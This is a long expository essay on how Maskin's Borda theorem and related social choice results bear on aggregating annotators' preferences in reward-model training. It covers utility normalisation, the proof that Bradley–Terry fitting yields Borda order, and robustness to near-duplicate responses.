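For four or more options, then, unrestricted domain, MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle are enough to single out the Borda rule. This list is close to Arrow's original one, with MIIA replacing IIA, anonymity replacing the weaker condition of non-dictatorship, and neutrality added. Ranking consistency is needed only when there are exactly three options.

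### Where the equal steps come from

MIIA permits a rule to respond to rank gaps but does not require it. A rule that satisfied MIIA while ignoring rank gaps would also satisfy IIA, and Arrow proved that no rule satisfying IIA can meet his other three conditions. Any rule that meets all of Maskin's axioms must therefore use rank gaps somewhere.

Borda's equal steps have a similar origin. If a third of the people hold each ranking in a Condorcet cycle, two thirds rank x one place above y and one third rank y two places above x. Symmetry requires a tie, so each two-place preference has to offset two one-place preferences. If five options rotate in the same way, one person who ranks x four places above y offsets four people who rank y one place above x. The argument assumes nothing about how strongly anyone feels, and the proof does not use the utilities and exchangeability with which Maskin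 justifies MIIA. He points out that none of his axioms deals directly with comparisons between people, and that Borda's way of making such comparisons follows only from the axioms together.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that equal steps measure intensity accurately. If everyone valued their four options, from first to last, at 10, 9, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, a scoring rule that awarded those points would match their utilities exactly. It would satisfy anonymity and neutrality but violate MIIA, because a one-place gap would add one point to x's lead at the top of a ranking and eight in the middle.

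Maskin argues that a society choosing its rule in advance cannot know how people's utilities are spaced. If it did know, MIIA would force it to discard useful information about intensity, just as IIA does. The theorem singles out Borda for someone who has rankings, knows nothing more about the values behind them, and accepts the other axioms. It does not settle whether developers of reward models are in that position.

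### Open questions

One of Maskin's five questions for further work is whether the theorem extends to finitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, show that it does if continuity is replaced with the axiom that a rule should not be overly sensitive to a small change in people's preferences. With four or more options, Gendler's theorem covers finite electorates without any such axiom.

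Maskin also suspects that, without continuity, a rule could differ from Borda only where Borda declares a tie. Gendler's result goes further for four or more options because it also determines the ties.

The theorem assumes that everyone has a strict ranking. Maskin conjectures that, if people can be indifferent between options, suitably adapted axioms lead to a Borda rule in which tied options share their points equally. Two options tied for first place out of three would get 2.5 points each instead of 3 and 2. He reports that Jeremiah Kim proved the conjecture for three options in 2023.

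The theorem also concerns rules that rank all the options, while many elections need only a winner. An earlier draft of Maskin's paper adapted the axioms to this case, but its proof covered only rules whose indifference curves are straight lines or polynomials. Nobody has checked whether the result holds for other rules.

Finally, some decisions call for treating voters or options unequally. Shareholders may have votes in proportion to their stakes, and a legislature may give the status quo an advantage over amendments. Borda rules with weighted voters or bonus points for some options satisfy the remaining axioms, but Maskin has no complete list of the rules that do.

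*Condorcet cycle elections with influential voting blocs* (Gendler, 2024) makes partial progress on anonymity. It studies rules that give every individual the same standing but may give some groups more influence than others of the same size. This can happen in elections with equal-sized constituencies, where votes concentrated in one constituency can have a different effect from the same number spread across many. When all rankings come from one Condorcet cycle and the number of voters is a multiple of three, only Borda rules satisfy this weaker condition together with MIIA and neutrality. For other sufficiently large numbers of voters, some non-Borda rules also satisfy these conditions. Those that also satisfy positive responsiveness or the Pareto principle agree with Borda at least 96% of the time, excluding elections that are as close as possible to a Borda tie.

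## Rank gaps and recorded intensity as measures of how much people care

Maskin's theorem compares only rules that take rankings as input, so it does not cover the information a developer gets by asking annotators how much better one response is than another. Maskin points out that this excludes range voting and approval voting, which use cardinal data. In range voting, people grade every option on a numerical scale and the highest total wins. In approval voting, they mark each option as acceptable or not. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer Borda to a rule that adds up grades.

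Someone can therefore agree with Maskin that intensity should count and still reject Borda, because his argument for Borda also depends on the premise that rankings are the only usable evidence of intensity. Maskin defends this premise in a footnote.

### How little a rank gap reveals

Suppose Ana values responses x, y and z at 10, 9.9 and 0, while Ben values them at 10, 0.1 and 0. Both submit the ranking x, y, z, so Borda scores the responses the same way for each of them as it would for someone with evenly spaced values of 10, 5 and 0. Yet Ana hardly cares whether she gets x or y, while Ben hardly cares whether he gets y or z. The difference in value between x and y is 99 times as large for Ben as for Ana, but the rank gap is one place for both.

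Such errors can cancel out in a large group. If people's utilities for three options are independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 10, their first, second and third choices are worth 7.5, 5 and 2.5 on average. These steps are equal, so Borda totals give the best possible estimate of total utility from rankings alone. But if most options are mediocre and a few are excellent, the step from second to first place should be larger. An exponential distribution is a standard model of this pattern, and it makes that step twice the one from third to second. A developer could learn which pattern holds from recorded grades, but not from rankings.

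### Maskin's case against asking people directly

Maskin gives three reasons for not using direct reports of utility. He follows Arrow and the economist Lionel Robbins, who rejected cardinal utility in 1932 because he saw no way to observe it.

If a person claims to prefer x to y, an observer can test the claim by offering both and seeing which one the person takes. Maskin knows of no such experiment for strength of preference, except one that uses lotteries. Suppose someone who ranks x above y and y above z is indifferent between getting y for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of x and a 30% chance of z. On a scale where x is worth 1 and z is worth 0, y is then worth 0.7.

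This contrast between choices and grades is much weaker for paid annotators, who usually receive the same pay whichever response they choose and may never use the finished chatbot. Marking x as "better" is a statement, just as marking it "much better" is, and a developer can check either only indirectly, for example by asking again later. Ordinary choices are not fully reliable either, since participants in the study of chatbot memory described earlier often failed to repeat their own. In a test that Maskin does not discuss, an observer offers a person x, or y plus a sum of money, and finds the sum at which the person switches. This measures the strength of the preference through real choices, but it allows comparisons between people only if a dollar matters equally to all of them.

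Maskin's second reason is that lotteries measure attitudes to risk as well as intensity. A cautious person may demand a high chance of x before giving up a guaranteed y, even if y is only moderately good. Maskin doubts that such caution should affect a choice that involves no uncertainty, such as an election. This objection doesn't apply to rating scales, because nobody has to consider a gamble to mark a response "much better". It is also somewhat weaker when people are choosing a language model, because a model produces different responses with different probabilities, and how people feel about a 5% chance of a terrible answer is relevant to that choice.

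His third reason is that people can exaggerate. Under a rule that adds grades, anyone who cares about the result can gain by overstating a preference, even with only two options, whereas majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie in that case. With three or more options, people can also gain by misreporting rankings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, covers rules that accept all rankings, always choose a single winner and allow at least three options to win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, it sometimes rewards a false ranking. Both grades and rankings can therefore be manipulated, though to different degrees.

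Annotators have a reason to exaggerate only if they care what the model will do and expect their labels to affect it. A contractor who labels hundreds of routine coding answers gains little by exaggerating and more by hurrying, but a campaigner who helps decide how a chatbot discusses abortion has a strong motive to exaggerate. Of Maskin's three reasons, the risk of exaggeration applies best to reward models, but how much it matters depends on who the annotators are and what they are judging.

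### Why a finer scale is not enough

Even accurate and sincere reports would leave a problem that Amartya Sen identified in 1970. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, gives a precise statement of it. Each person i assigns a utility uᵢ(x) to every option x. Differences on one person's scale are meaningful, but each scale has its own zero and its own unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The collective ranking must therefore stay the same if we replace each person's utilities with

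aᵢuᵢ(x) + bᵢ

where aᵢ is any positive number, bᵢ is any number, and both can differ from person to person. Sen also adapted IIA, so that the collective order of x and y may depend only on the utilities that people assign to x and y. He proved that, with three or more options, no rule can meet these two requirements together with unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle and non-dictatorship. Arrow's impossibility remains, even though the rule now has far more data.

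Ana's utilities of 10 for x and 9.9 for y show why. Multiplying them by 100 and subtracting 990 leaves x at 10 but moves y to 0. This change of scale must not affect the result, and the rule may look only at x and y, so it has to treat her tiny preference the same as a huge one. Any two utilities can be rescaled in this way to any other two in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the order, and Arrow's theorem applies. Sen likewise wrote that cardinality alone does not seem to help.

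Replacing "better or worse" with a seven-point scale therefore achieves nothing unless the developer changes one of the other assumptions. The developer could, for example, assume that everyone's utility is measured in the same units. Adding utilities then makes sense, as in classical utilitarianism.

Another solution is to give up IIA and use other options to set each person's scale. For Ana, the difference between x and y is 1% of the difference between x and z. That ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit she uses, so a rule can compare it with Ben's, which is 99%. Arrow later acknowledged, in a passage Baccelli quotes, that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

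Baccelli also describes a less familiar solution that keeps IIA. If every scale has a true zero and all utilities are positive, a rule can multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. If a change of unit doubles one person's utilities, the product doubles for every option and the ranking stays the same. But rating scales for responses seldom have a true zero, and it is unclear what it would mean for one response to be three times as good as another.

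Borda gives up IIA, but it compares ranks instead of ratios of utilities. Third place out of five means the same for everyone, whatever the scale of their utilities. Maskin's axioms imply that one person's two-place gap counts as much as two people's one-place gaps. Baccelli concludes that Borda compares people, but on something other than their welfare. Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed this point as trivial, since even choosing a dictator requires comparing something. Baccelli replies that giving up IIA helps only because it makes new comparisons between people possible. If this is right, collecting only rankings does not let a developer avoid comparing annotators.

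### Rules that put people on a common scale

Range voting takes the scale as given and counts one person's 8 as equal to another's, even though the two people may not feel equally strongly. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, suggest that one can see range voting as a convention for reaching a fair agreement where there is no fact about how feelings compare. Adding a response z can change the order of x and y if people stretch their grades to fill the scale, but not if they grade each response on its own merits.

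Relative utilitarianism does this stretching for everyone. It converts each person's utilities to a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then adds them:

sᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule much as Maskin derived Borda, by weakening Arrow's axioms and proving that only one rule satisfied the weakened set. They describe the main change as removing from IIA the requirement that collective preferences ignore intensity. Their theorem leads to a different rule because it starts from preferences over lotteries, while Maskin's starts from rankings. So relaxing IIA to let intensity count does not by itself lead to Borda, because the resulting rule also depends heavily on the type of data used. Maskin's objection to using attitudes to risk applies directly to their version, but a developer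 could apply the same formula to grades.

Borda is the special case of relative utilitarianism in which everyone's options are evenly spaced in utility. If Ana's utilities are 10, 9.9 and 0, relative utilitarianism rescales them to 1, 0.99 and 0, while her Borda scores, rescaled to the same range, are 1, 0.5 and 0.

Relative utilitarianism is also sensitive to which other options are included. If someone values x at 10, y at 5 and z at 0, the scaled difference between x and y is 0.5. Adding an option worth −90 reduces it to 0.05. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, says that no such method of rescaling can satisfy IIA or be immune to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and is not dictatorial.

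Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of each person's utilities, which measures how widely those utilities spread around their average. They developed this method mainly for weighing rival moral theories, but they regard comparing different people's utilities as the same problem. For example, suppose Carla and Dev value four options as follows.

| Person | w | x | y | z |
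|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Carla likes w best and y least, and Dev has the opposite view. The rules weigh their disagreement about w and y differently.

| Rule | Carla's lead for w | Dev's lead for y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 points | 3 points | Tie |
| Relative utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Variance normalisation | 2.21 | 2.77 | y above w |

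The last row divides each person's difference of 10 by the standard deviation of their utilities, the square root of the variance. The standard deviation is 4.53 for Carla and 3.61 for Dev. Carla sees two good options and two bad ones, so she has a large preference in four of the six possible comparisons. Dev has only one preference that large. If both have the same range, Carla has more influence over a typical choice, and equalising the variance corrects for this.

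Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want to give everyone an "equal say", and they measure a person's say by how far their utilities are from complete indifference, where every option has the same value. If each list of utilities is a point in space, its straight-line distance from the nearest point of indifference is proportional to the standard deviation of the utilities, so an equal say requires equal variance. Other ways of measuring distance favour other methods, and one of them leads back to relative utilitarianism. A separate argument is based on how much a person can expect to gain from a tiny increase in voting weight. Making this gain equal for everyone also requires equal variance. Cotton-Barratt et al. describe their preference for variance as tentative, which seems right, since both arguments depend on choices about what "equal say" means.

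Borda meets any of these standards if we apply them to points instead of utilities. Every strict ranking of four options produces the same four numbers, so everyone's points have the same range and variance. Borda achieves this equality by discarding the differences between people like Carla and Dev.

For reward models, it matters a great deal whether a developer rescales within each prompt or across many prompts, because annotators often see just two responses per prompt. If the developer rescales within such a prompt, relative utilitarianism gives each annotator's favourite 1 and the other response 0, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same. Equalising the variance also removes any intensity the annotators recorded, and both methods become majority rule, as does Borda.

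Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour setting each scale across all the decisions that might arise, partly so that some decisions can matter more than others. They also prove that rescaling within each decision can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. A developer could follow their advice by dividing each annotator's grades by the spread of those grades over many prompts. But if annotators judge different prompts, their spreads may differ because of the prompts, and dividing by the spread would then remove real differences in importance.

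Rescaling within the prompt also gives annotators equal say when their stakes differ. In the earlier example, it would erase the fact that three annotators each had four times as much at stake as each of the other seven. One defence is that fairness requires rescaling, because otherwise a "utility monster" with enormously strong preferences could dominate every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that it is fair to treat everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. One person may be fully satisfied by cheap food and another only by caviar, and it is not obvious that the two outcomes should count as equally good.

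### When Borda overrules a majority

An example from Nitzan and Nitzan, with the options relabelled, shows how far Borda can depart from majority rule. Six people rank five options y, x, z, v, w, and five people rank them x, w, z, v, y. With points running from four for first place to none for last, x gets 38 points and y gets 24. Borda therefore picks x, although more than half of the people rank y first.

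Each of the five contributes four points to x's lead over y, while each of the six takes away only one. Supporters of majority rule object that everyone should count equally in the choice between x and y. They can add that the five have a four-point gap only because three other options happen to be on the list. Without those options, y would win by six votes to five.

Such reversals may be uncommon. In Nitzan and Nitzan's simulations, Borda and majority rule ordered between 2% and 10% of pairs differently. Majority rule scored better than Borda on their measure of cost, described earlier, for every number of options and voters they tried, but only slightly better with three options and 51 voters. Plurality rule scores better than majority rule on the same measure, even though it ignores everything below first place, and anyone who uses the measure to reject Borda must accept that result too.

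Donald Saari, the mathematician who anticipated MIIA, has defended Borda against the majority objection for decades. Marginal Revolution cites his finding that Borda is the only scoring rule guaranteed never to rank an option that loses every head-to-head vote above one that wins them all. Saari (1999) also argues that the Condorcet winner is a seriously flawed standard. One of his main arguments concerns groups whose preferences appear to cancel out, as in this example.

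| Ranking | Original five people | Six newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 3 | 0 |
| y, x, z | 2 | 2 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 2 |
| z, y, x | 0 | 2 |

Among the original five, x beats y by three votes to two and everyone ranks z last, so x is the clear winner. The newcomers form a Condorcet cycle in which each option has two first places, two second places and two last places. As a group, they seem to give no reason to favour any option, yet adding them makes y the majority winner, since y now beats x by six votes to five and also beats z. Under the Borda rule, each option gets 12 points from the newcomers, so x stays first with 25 points to y's 24.

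A supporter of majority rule can reply that the newcomers are not neutral between x and y, because four of the six prefer y. Their preferences cancel when one looks at whole rankings but not when one looks only at x and y, and the original dispute is about which of these to use. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, argues that Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for Borda both fail. He also thinks that neither side can convince the other by argument. Saari (2006) replied in *Which is better*, but the cancellation argument still relies on a premise that majoritarians reject.

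Saari's complaint that head-to-head votes discard information also applies to Borda when grades are available. *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, a page on a website that promotes range voting, points out that turning grades into rankings discards information too. A developer who accepts Saari's reasoning and already has reliable grades should use the grades.

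Others would ignore intensity even if they could measure it perfectly. They think people are entitled to an equal vote on a shared decision, and that being more excitable or dogmatic should not earn anyone extra influence. The losing minority may still need protection, but constitutions usually provide it through special majorities or guaranteed rights. A developer could similarly forbid certain harmful responses and let majorities decide the rest. The developer would still need a way to handle cycles, such as maximal lotteries, which choose among options at random with probabilities based on majority margins.

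The case for an equal vote is strongest when a chatbot has to take one position on a contested public question, and weaker when the score is supposed to measure how well a response serves its readers. Suppose a response is slightly duller for six readers but spares five others a serious misunderstanding. An equal vote would reject it six to five because it ignores how much each reader gains or loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly distinguishes voting, where rankings may be the only information available, from judging welfare, where richer information may be justified.

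The majority objection applies to any rule that gives weight to intensity. Range voting can overrule a majority when the minority reports stronger preferences, even if there are only two options. Borda can overrule a majority only when there are more than two options, because the reversal depends on where people placed the others.

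## Why standard reward training already ranks responses much as Borda does

A developer who pools annotators' choices and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model has, in an idealised case, already adopted the Borda rule. In that case, the developer knows exactly what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair, and the reward model can give each response any score. The scores that minimise the training loss then rank the responses by their Borda scores. Real training meets neither condition fully, so it only approximates the Borda rule.

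The theorem holds whether annotators are firmly divided or merely inconsistent, since the loss is the same either way.

### The proof

Take one prompt and write P(x ≻ c) for the share of annotators who prefer response x to response c. The Borda score of x is its average win rate:

Borda(x) = average over c of P(x ≻ c)

Here c is drawn at random from the pool of responses that supplies the training comparisons. If c is x, the comparison counts as a tie, or half a win.

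Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which starts by asking how the loss changes when r(x) moves slightly and every other score stays put. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), the function that turns a gap in score into a predicted probability. The slope of the loss is then a positive constant times

average over c of [σ(r(x) − r(c)) − P(x ≻ c)]

The first term is the win rate that the model predicts for x, and the second is its actual win rate. At the minimum the slope must be zero, so the two are equal:

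Borda(x) = average over c of σ(r(x) − r(c))

The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's overall win rate, though they may get individual pairs wrong.

Let f(t) be the average over c of σ(t − r(c)), which is the predicted win rate of a response with score t. This function rises with t, and it is the same for every response because all responses are compared against the same pool. Since Borda(x) = f(r(x)), a response with a higher r(x) also has a higher Borda score, and vice versa.

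The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, but it does not always have one. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) explains that a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. If everyone ranks w last, no chain starts from w, and the loss keeps falling as w's score drops without limit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The penalty adds a term to the equation that also rises with the score, so the order is still Borda's.

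### From chess tournaments to chatbots

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In a tournament, the equation in the proof means that each player's expected number of wins must equal the actual number.

Accounts differ on how much of the theorem Zermelo proved. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) credit him with the full result for complete data, which is that his ratings always order the options by average win rate. Halpern and colleagues credit him only with the equation, and find the closest match to their theorem in Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to human feedback. They treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning something that affects the choice but is not an input to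 the reward model.

Camps and colleagues had already seen that Zermelo's method can rank a majority's first choice below another item. In their example, 18 committee members divide a budget among four items. Ten of them put item a first, but the method gives a only 30% of the budget and gives item b 39%. They regarded this as a defect and designed a correction that restores the majority's favourite.

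### Why pairwise choices are enough

Voting theorists usually define Borda on complete rankings, while an annotator often sees only two responses. The missing rankings turn out not to matter. If last place earns zero points, the points that x gets from one person equal the number of responses ranked below it, which is also the number of pairwise choices that x would win if that person judged every pair. The person's rank gap between x and y is therefore x's wins minus y's wins. Adding up over everyone gives

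sum of rank gaps between x and y = total wins of x − total wins of y

where a gap counts as negative if the person prefers y. The right-hand side requires only a tally for each pair. Different people can judge different pairs, provided that those who judge each pair are representative of the whole group.

In Maskin's scenario 3, where 45 people rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z, the rank gaps give x its 35-point lead over y. Counting pairwise wins gives the same lead. Response x wins 45 choices against y and all 100 against z, for a total of 145, while y wins 55 against each rival, for a total of 110.

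Brandl and Peters (2018), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*, express the same fact through majority margins. They halve the sum of an option's margins of victory and defeat, then add n(m − 1)/2 for n people and m options to get the usual Borda points. For x, the margins are −10 and +100, so it gets 90/2 + 100 = 145 points.

No other scoring rule has this property, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove. Their argument compares two small electorates like these:

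| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First electorate | y, x, z | z, x, y |
| Second electorate | x, y, z | z, y, x |

Every pairwise vote is tied in both electorates, so pairwise data cannot distinguish them. Yet plurality rule puts x last in the first electorate and y last in the second. Any other scoring rule with unequal steps between places also treats x and y differently in the two electorates, while Borda ties all three options in both. Maskin derived Borda's equal steps from his axioms, but they also follow from the form of the data when a developer has only pairwise shares and wants a scoring rule.

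### Maskin's example as training data

If a developer trains on scenario 3 with equally many comparisons of each pair, the win totals, in shares rather than head counts, are 1.45 for x, 1.10 for y and 0.45 for z. Only gaps between scores matter, so y's score can be set to 0. The fitted scores for x and z are then about 0.53 and −0.99. The reward model therefore scores x above y, although 55% of annotators prefer y to x.

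| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 45% | 63% |
| x over z | 100% | 82% |
| y over z | 55% | 73% |

The model is wrong by about 18 percentage points on every pair, but each response's errors cancel. For example, the model overstates x's win rate against y by about 18 points and understates its win rate against z by the same amount, so x's overall win rate is correct.

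No set of scores could fit all three pairs. To match the two close votes exactly, y's score would have to be 0.20 above both x's and z's. That would tie x with z, although everyone prefers x to z, and the average losses on the three pairs would add up to 2.07, compared with 1.71 for the fitted scores. Moving x above y increases the error on the close vote between them but greatly reduces the error on the unanimous vote between x and z.

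Intensity also affects the rewards in this way. In scenario 4, the 45 people rank x, y, z instead, which leaves everyone's choice between x and y unchanged. But y now beats z unanimously rather than by 55% to 45%. Response z never wins, so the fit needs a penalty, and if the penalty is very small, y's reward is about 0.20 higher than x's. The reward model violates IIA just as Borda does. No annotator reported a strong or weak preference in either scenario. The information about rank gaps comes entirely from choices that involve z.

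### Two tests

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows the same reversal in a trained language model. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to choose a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 comparisons from a population with the same preferences as the paper's five-person example, in which Borda favours red and the majority favours blue. After standard training, the model almost always answered red. When they removed green from the options and trained again, it almost always answered blue. They also tried a Condorcet cycle, which Borda scores as a three-way tie. The model settled on one colour, green in the reported run, although the simulated preferences did not favour it.

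Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their test so that Borda scores and average utilities would differ. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 was worth a to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average value was still a. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range. The Borda score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45, because an option of 0.8 or more loses nearly all its comparisons when it is worth nothing. Ordinary preference learning produced scores that closely followed the Borda curve.

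Both tests support the theorem under conditions close to its assumptions. The first used one prompt and three one-word answers, and the second used a single number as input, so neither reward model had to generalise much.

### The effect of sampling

The Borda score in the theorem is an average over the responses that the developer samples, and a response that appears more often in the pool carries more weight. In scenario 3, let w be z's share of the pool. The lead of x over y is then

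0.45w − 0.05(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.05

If the three responses are equally common, x leads by about 0.12. With the same annotators and rankings, y comes first if z makes up less than 10% of the pool.

In ordinary Borda, a person who prefers x to y adds one point to x's lead over y, plus one for each option between them. In standard reward training, the person instead adds the share of the pool that lies between x and y, plus half the combined share of x and y themselves. Responses that the language model produces often therefore count for more as evidence of intensity. This seems unjustified, since their frequency reflects the model that generated them, not how anyone feels about them. Maskin's MIIA counts the options between x and y however common they are, so the fitted order matches his rule only if the developer samples all responses equally often.

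The theorem also requires every response to be compared with the same pool of alternatives. Camps and colleagues point out that the ranking can easily stop matching average win rates when the data are incomplete. A response that wins half its comparisons against strong alternatives may then score higher than one that wins 60% against weak ones. This is an advantage for chess ratings, because players in a tournament may face opponents of very different strength.

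### Majority votes before training

Many developers collect several judgements of each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this practice is common in prominent systems and treats the minority's judgements as noise. It also replaces Borda with a different voting rule.

The theorem still applies, but to data altered so that every share is 0% or 100%. A response's win rate is now the proportion of its rivals it beats by majority vote, which is the Copeland rule. In scenario 3, y beats both rivals, x beats only z, and z beats neither, so the order is y, x, z. The majority's favourite wins, and the unanimous preference for x over z counts no more than the 55% preference for y over x.

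Copeland always gives a ranking, although it may contain ties, and it satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Pareto, so by Gendler's theorem it must violate MIIA when there are four or more options. A developer who takes majority votes before training gives up Maskin's way of counting intensity, perhaps without intending to. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest separating the prediction of preferences from the choice of voting rule. A developer could first train a model to predict what share of people would prefer one response to another, then apply Borda, Copeland or another rule that needs only those shares.

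A similar case arises when each pair has only one judgement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that standard training satisfies Condorcet consistency, meaning it ranks a Condorcet winner first, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This need not conflict with the Borda theorem, because with one label per pair every recorded vote is unanimous, so the fitted scores rank responses as Copeland does on those labels.

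However, the labels may not reflect the majority of the population. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair in scenario 3, x wins both its comparisons 45% of the time and y wins both of its own 30% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the three labels form a cycle. If the reward model generalises across many similar prompts, these chance variations may average out and bring the result back towards Borda.

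### What adopting Borda would change

In the idealised case, a developer who is persuaded by Maskin and already trains on individual choices could replace the fitted scores with average win rates without changing the ranking of responses. Only the gaps between the scores would change. The theorem does not cover these gaps, but they affect the finished language model. In scenario 3, if x, y and z start out equally likely and β, the strength of the final training stage, is 5, the fitted scores lead the model to give x about 93% of the time and y about 7%.

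The final stage also preserves Borda order in a limited sense. Halpern and colleagues show that the response with the highest Borda score gains the most relative to its original probability. It may not become the most common response, because a very rare response can gain the most and still be rare.

An and Du note that developers can end up with Borda even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. This affects which responses a chatbot learns to give, because Borda favours those that do reasonably well with almost everyone over those that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard objection that this can reward blandness.

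Standard training does not use recorded intensity, because "slightly better" and "much better" each count as one win in the loss. A developer who wants to use annotators' reports of intensity has to change the loss or the data. The same is true of a developer who wants majorities to prevail, who could, for example, take majority votes before training.

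## Where Maskin's assumptions fail for learned reward models

Maskin's theorem covers a single election in which every voter ranks all the options on a fixed, finite list, and the rule only has to produce a collective ranking. A reward model is fitted to a few judgements from each annotator and has to score new responses that a language model generates across a great many prompts. The final stage of training then uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

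### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer x to y and the other 40% prefer y to x. With only two options, Borda agrees with majority rule and puts x first. Now suppose the language model also produces y′, a slightly clumsy paraphrase of y, and everyone ranks it immediately below y.

| Ranking | Share of annotators | Points for x | Points for y | Points for y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
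| x, y, y′ | 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| y, y′, x | 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Borda now puts y first, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. The paraphrase sits between y and x in the rankings of the 40%, so Borda treats each of those people as preferring y twice as strongly as before. More paraphrases can overturn larger majorities. If 90% prefer x, nine paraphrases are enough, because each of the remaining 10% adds ten points to y's lead.

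MIIA permits this, even though it excludes spoilers as Maskin defines them. If everyone ranked y′ last, which in his framework means that it didn't exist, x would lead y by 1.6 points to 1.4. When the paraphrase is added, the 40% rank it between y and x, so MIIA allows the order of x and y to change. y′ is not a spoiler because nobody ranks it first, and it helps y, the response it resembles, rather than taking votes from it.

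A developer who can read the responses knows that where y′ falls in a ranking is almost no evidence of preference intensity, so the exchangeability assumption does not hold for them.

Near-duplicate responses are also common. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. The number of wordings in the training data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, and has little to do with what annotators want.

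The example relies on everyone finding the paraphrase slightly worse. If annotators were evenly split between y and y′, x would keep its lead, with an average of 1.2 wins against 0.9 for each version of y. But with three different answers, duplicates can change the winner even when annotators are indifferent between the copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives such a case. With the options relabelled, 40% of people rank them x, y, z, 30% rank them z, x, y, and 30% rank them y, z, x. Each person usually chooses according to their ranking but sometimes makes a mistake.

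| Response | Borda score with one copy of z | Borda score with two copies of z |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| y | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| z | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of response z changes the winner from x to y, even though z comes last both before and after. This happens because y beats z in 64% of comparisons while x beats z in only 45%, and the copy makes both results count twice.

### Giving duplicates less weight

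Procaccia and colleagues turn this problem into a formal requirement called robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no original response's score by more than δ, and the two similar responses receive scores within δ of each other. Standard reward training fails this requirement, as the example with two copies of z shows.

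To fix this, they weight each response by how distinctive it is. The developer represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

For example, suppose three responses lie at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square with sides of length 1, and have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third response at (0.9, 1) reduces the weights of the first two to about 0.34 and 0.24. The third and its duplicate together have a weight of about 0.42, only a little more than the third had alone.

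The fitted scores then rank responses by a weighted win rate that counts a group of paraphrases roughly as one opponent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if every annotator values similar responses similarly, so that choices between near-duplicates split almost evenly.

That condition excludes the first example, where everyone preferred y to its paraphrase y′. If x has half the weight in that example and y and y′ have a quarter each, the weighted win rates are 55% for x and 57.5% for y, so the weights narrow y's lead but don't remove it. A paraphrase with an obvious typo could produce this pattern, since almost everyone would prefer the clean version.

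A small test supports the method. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under standard training, but hardly changed the averages under weighted training. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it does not show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

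The method also requires the developer to choose how to measure similarity between responses, although it removes the need to find duplicates. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee holds only relative to that measure. They note that maximal lotteries, which choose at random according to majority margins, are immune to exact duplicates but can still be affected by approximate ones.

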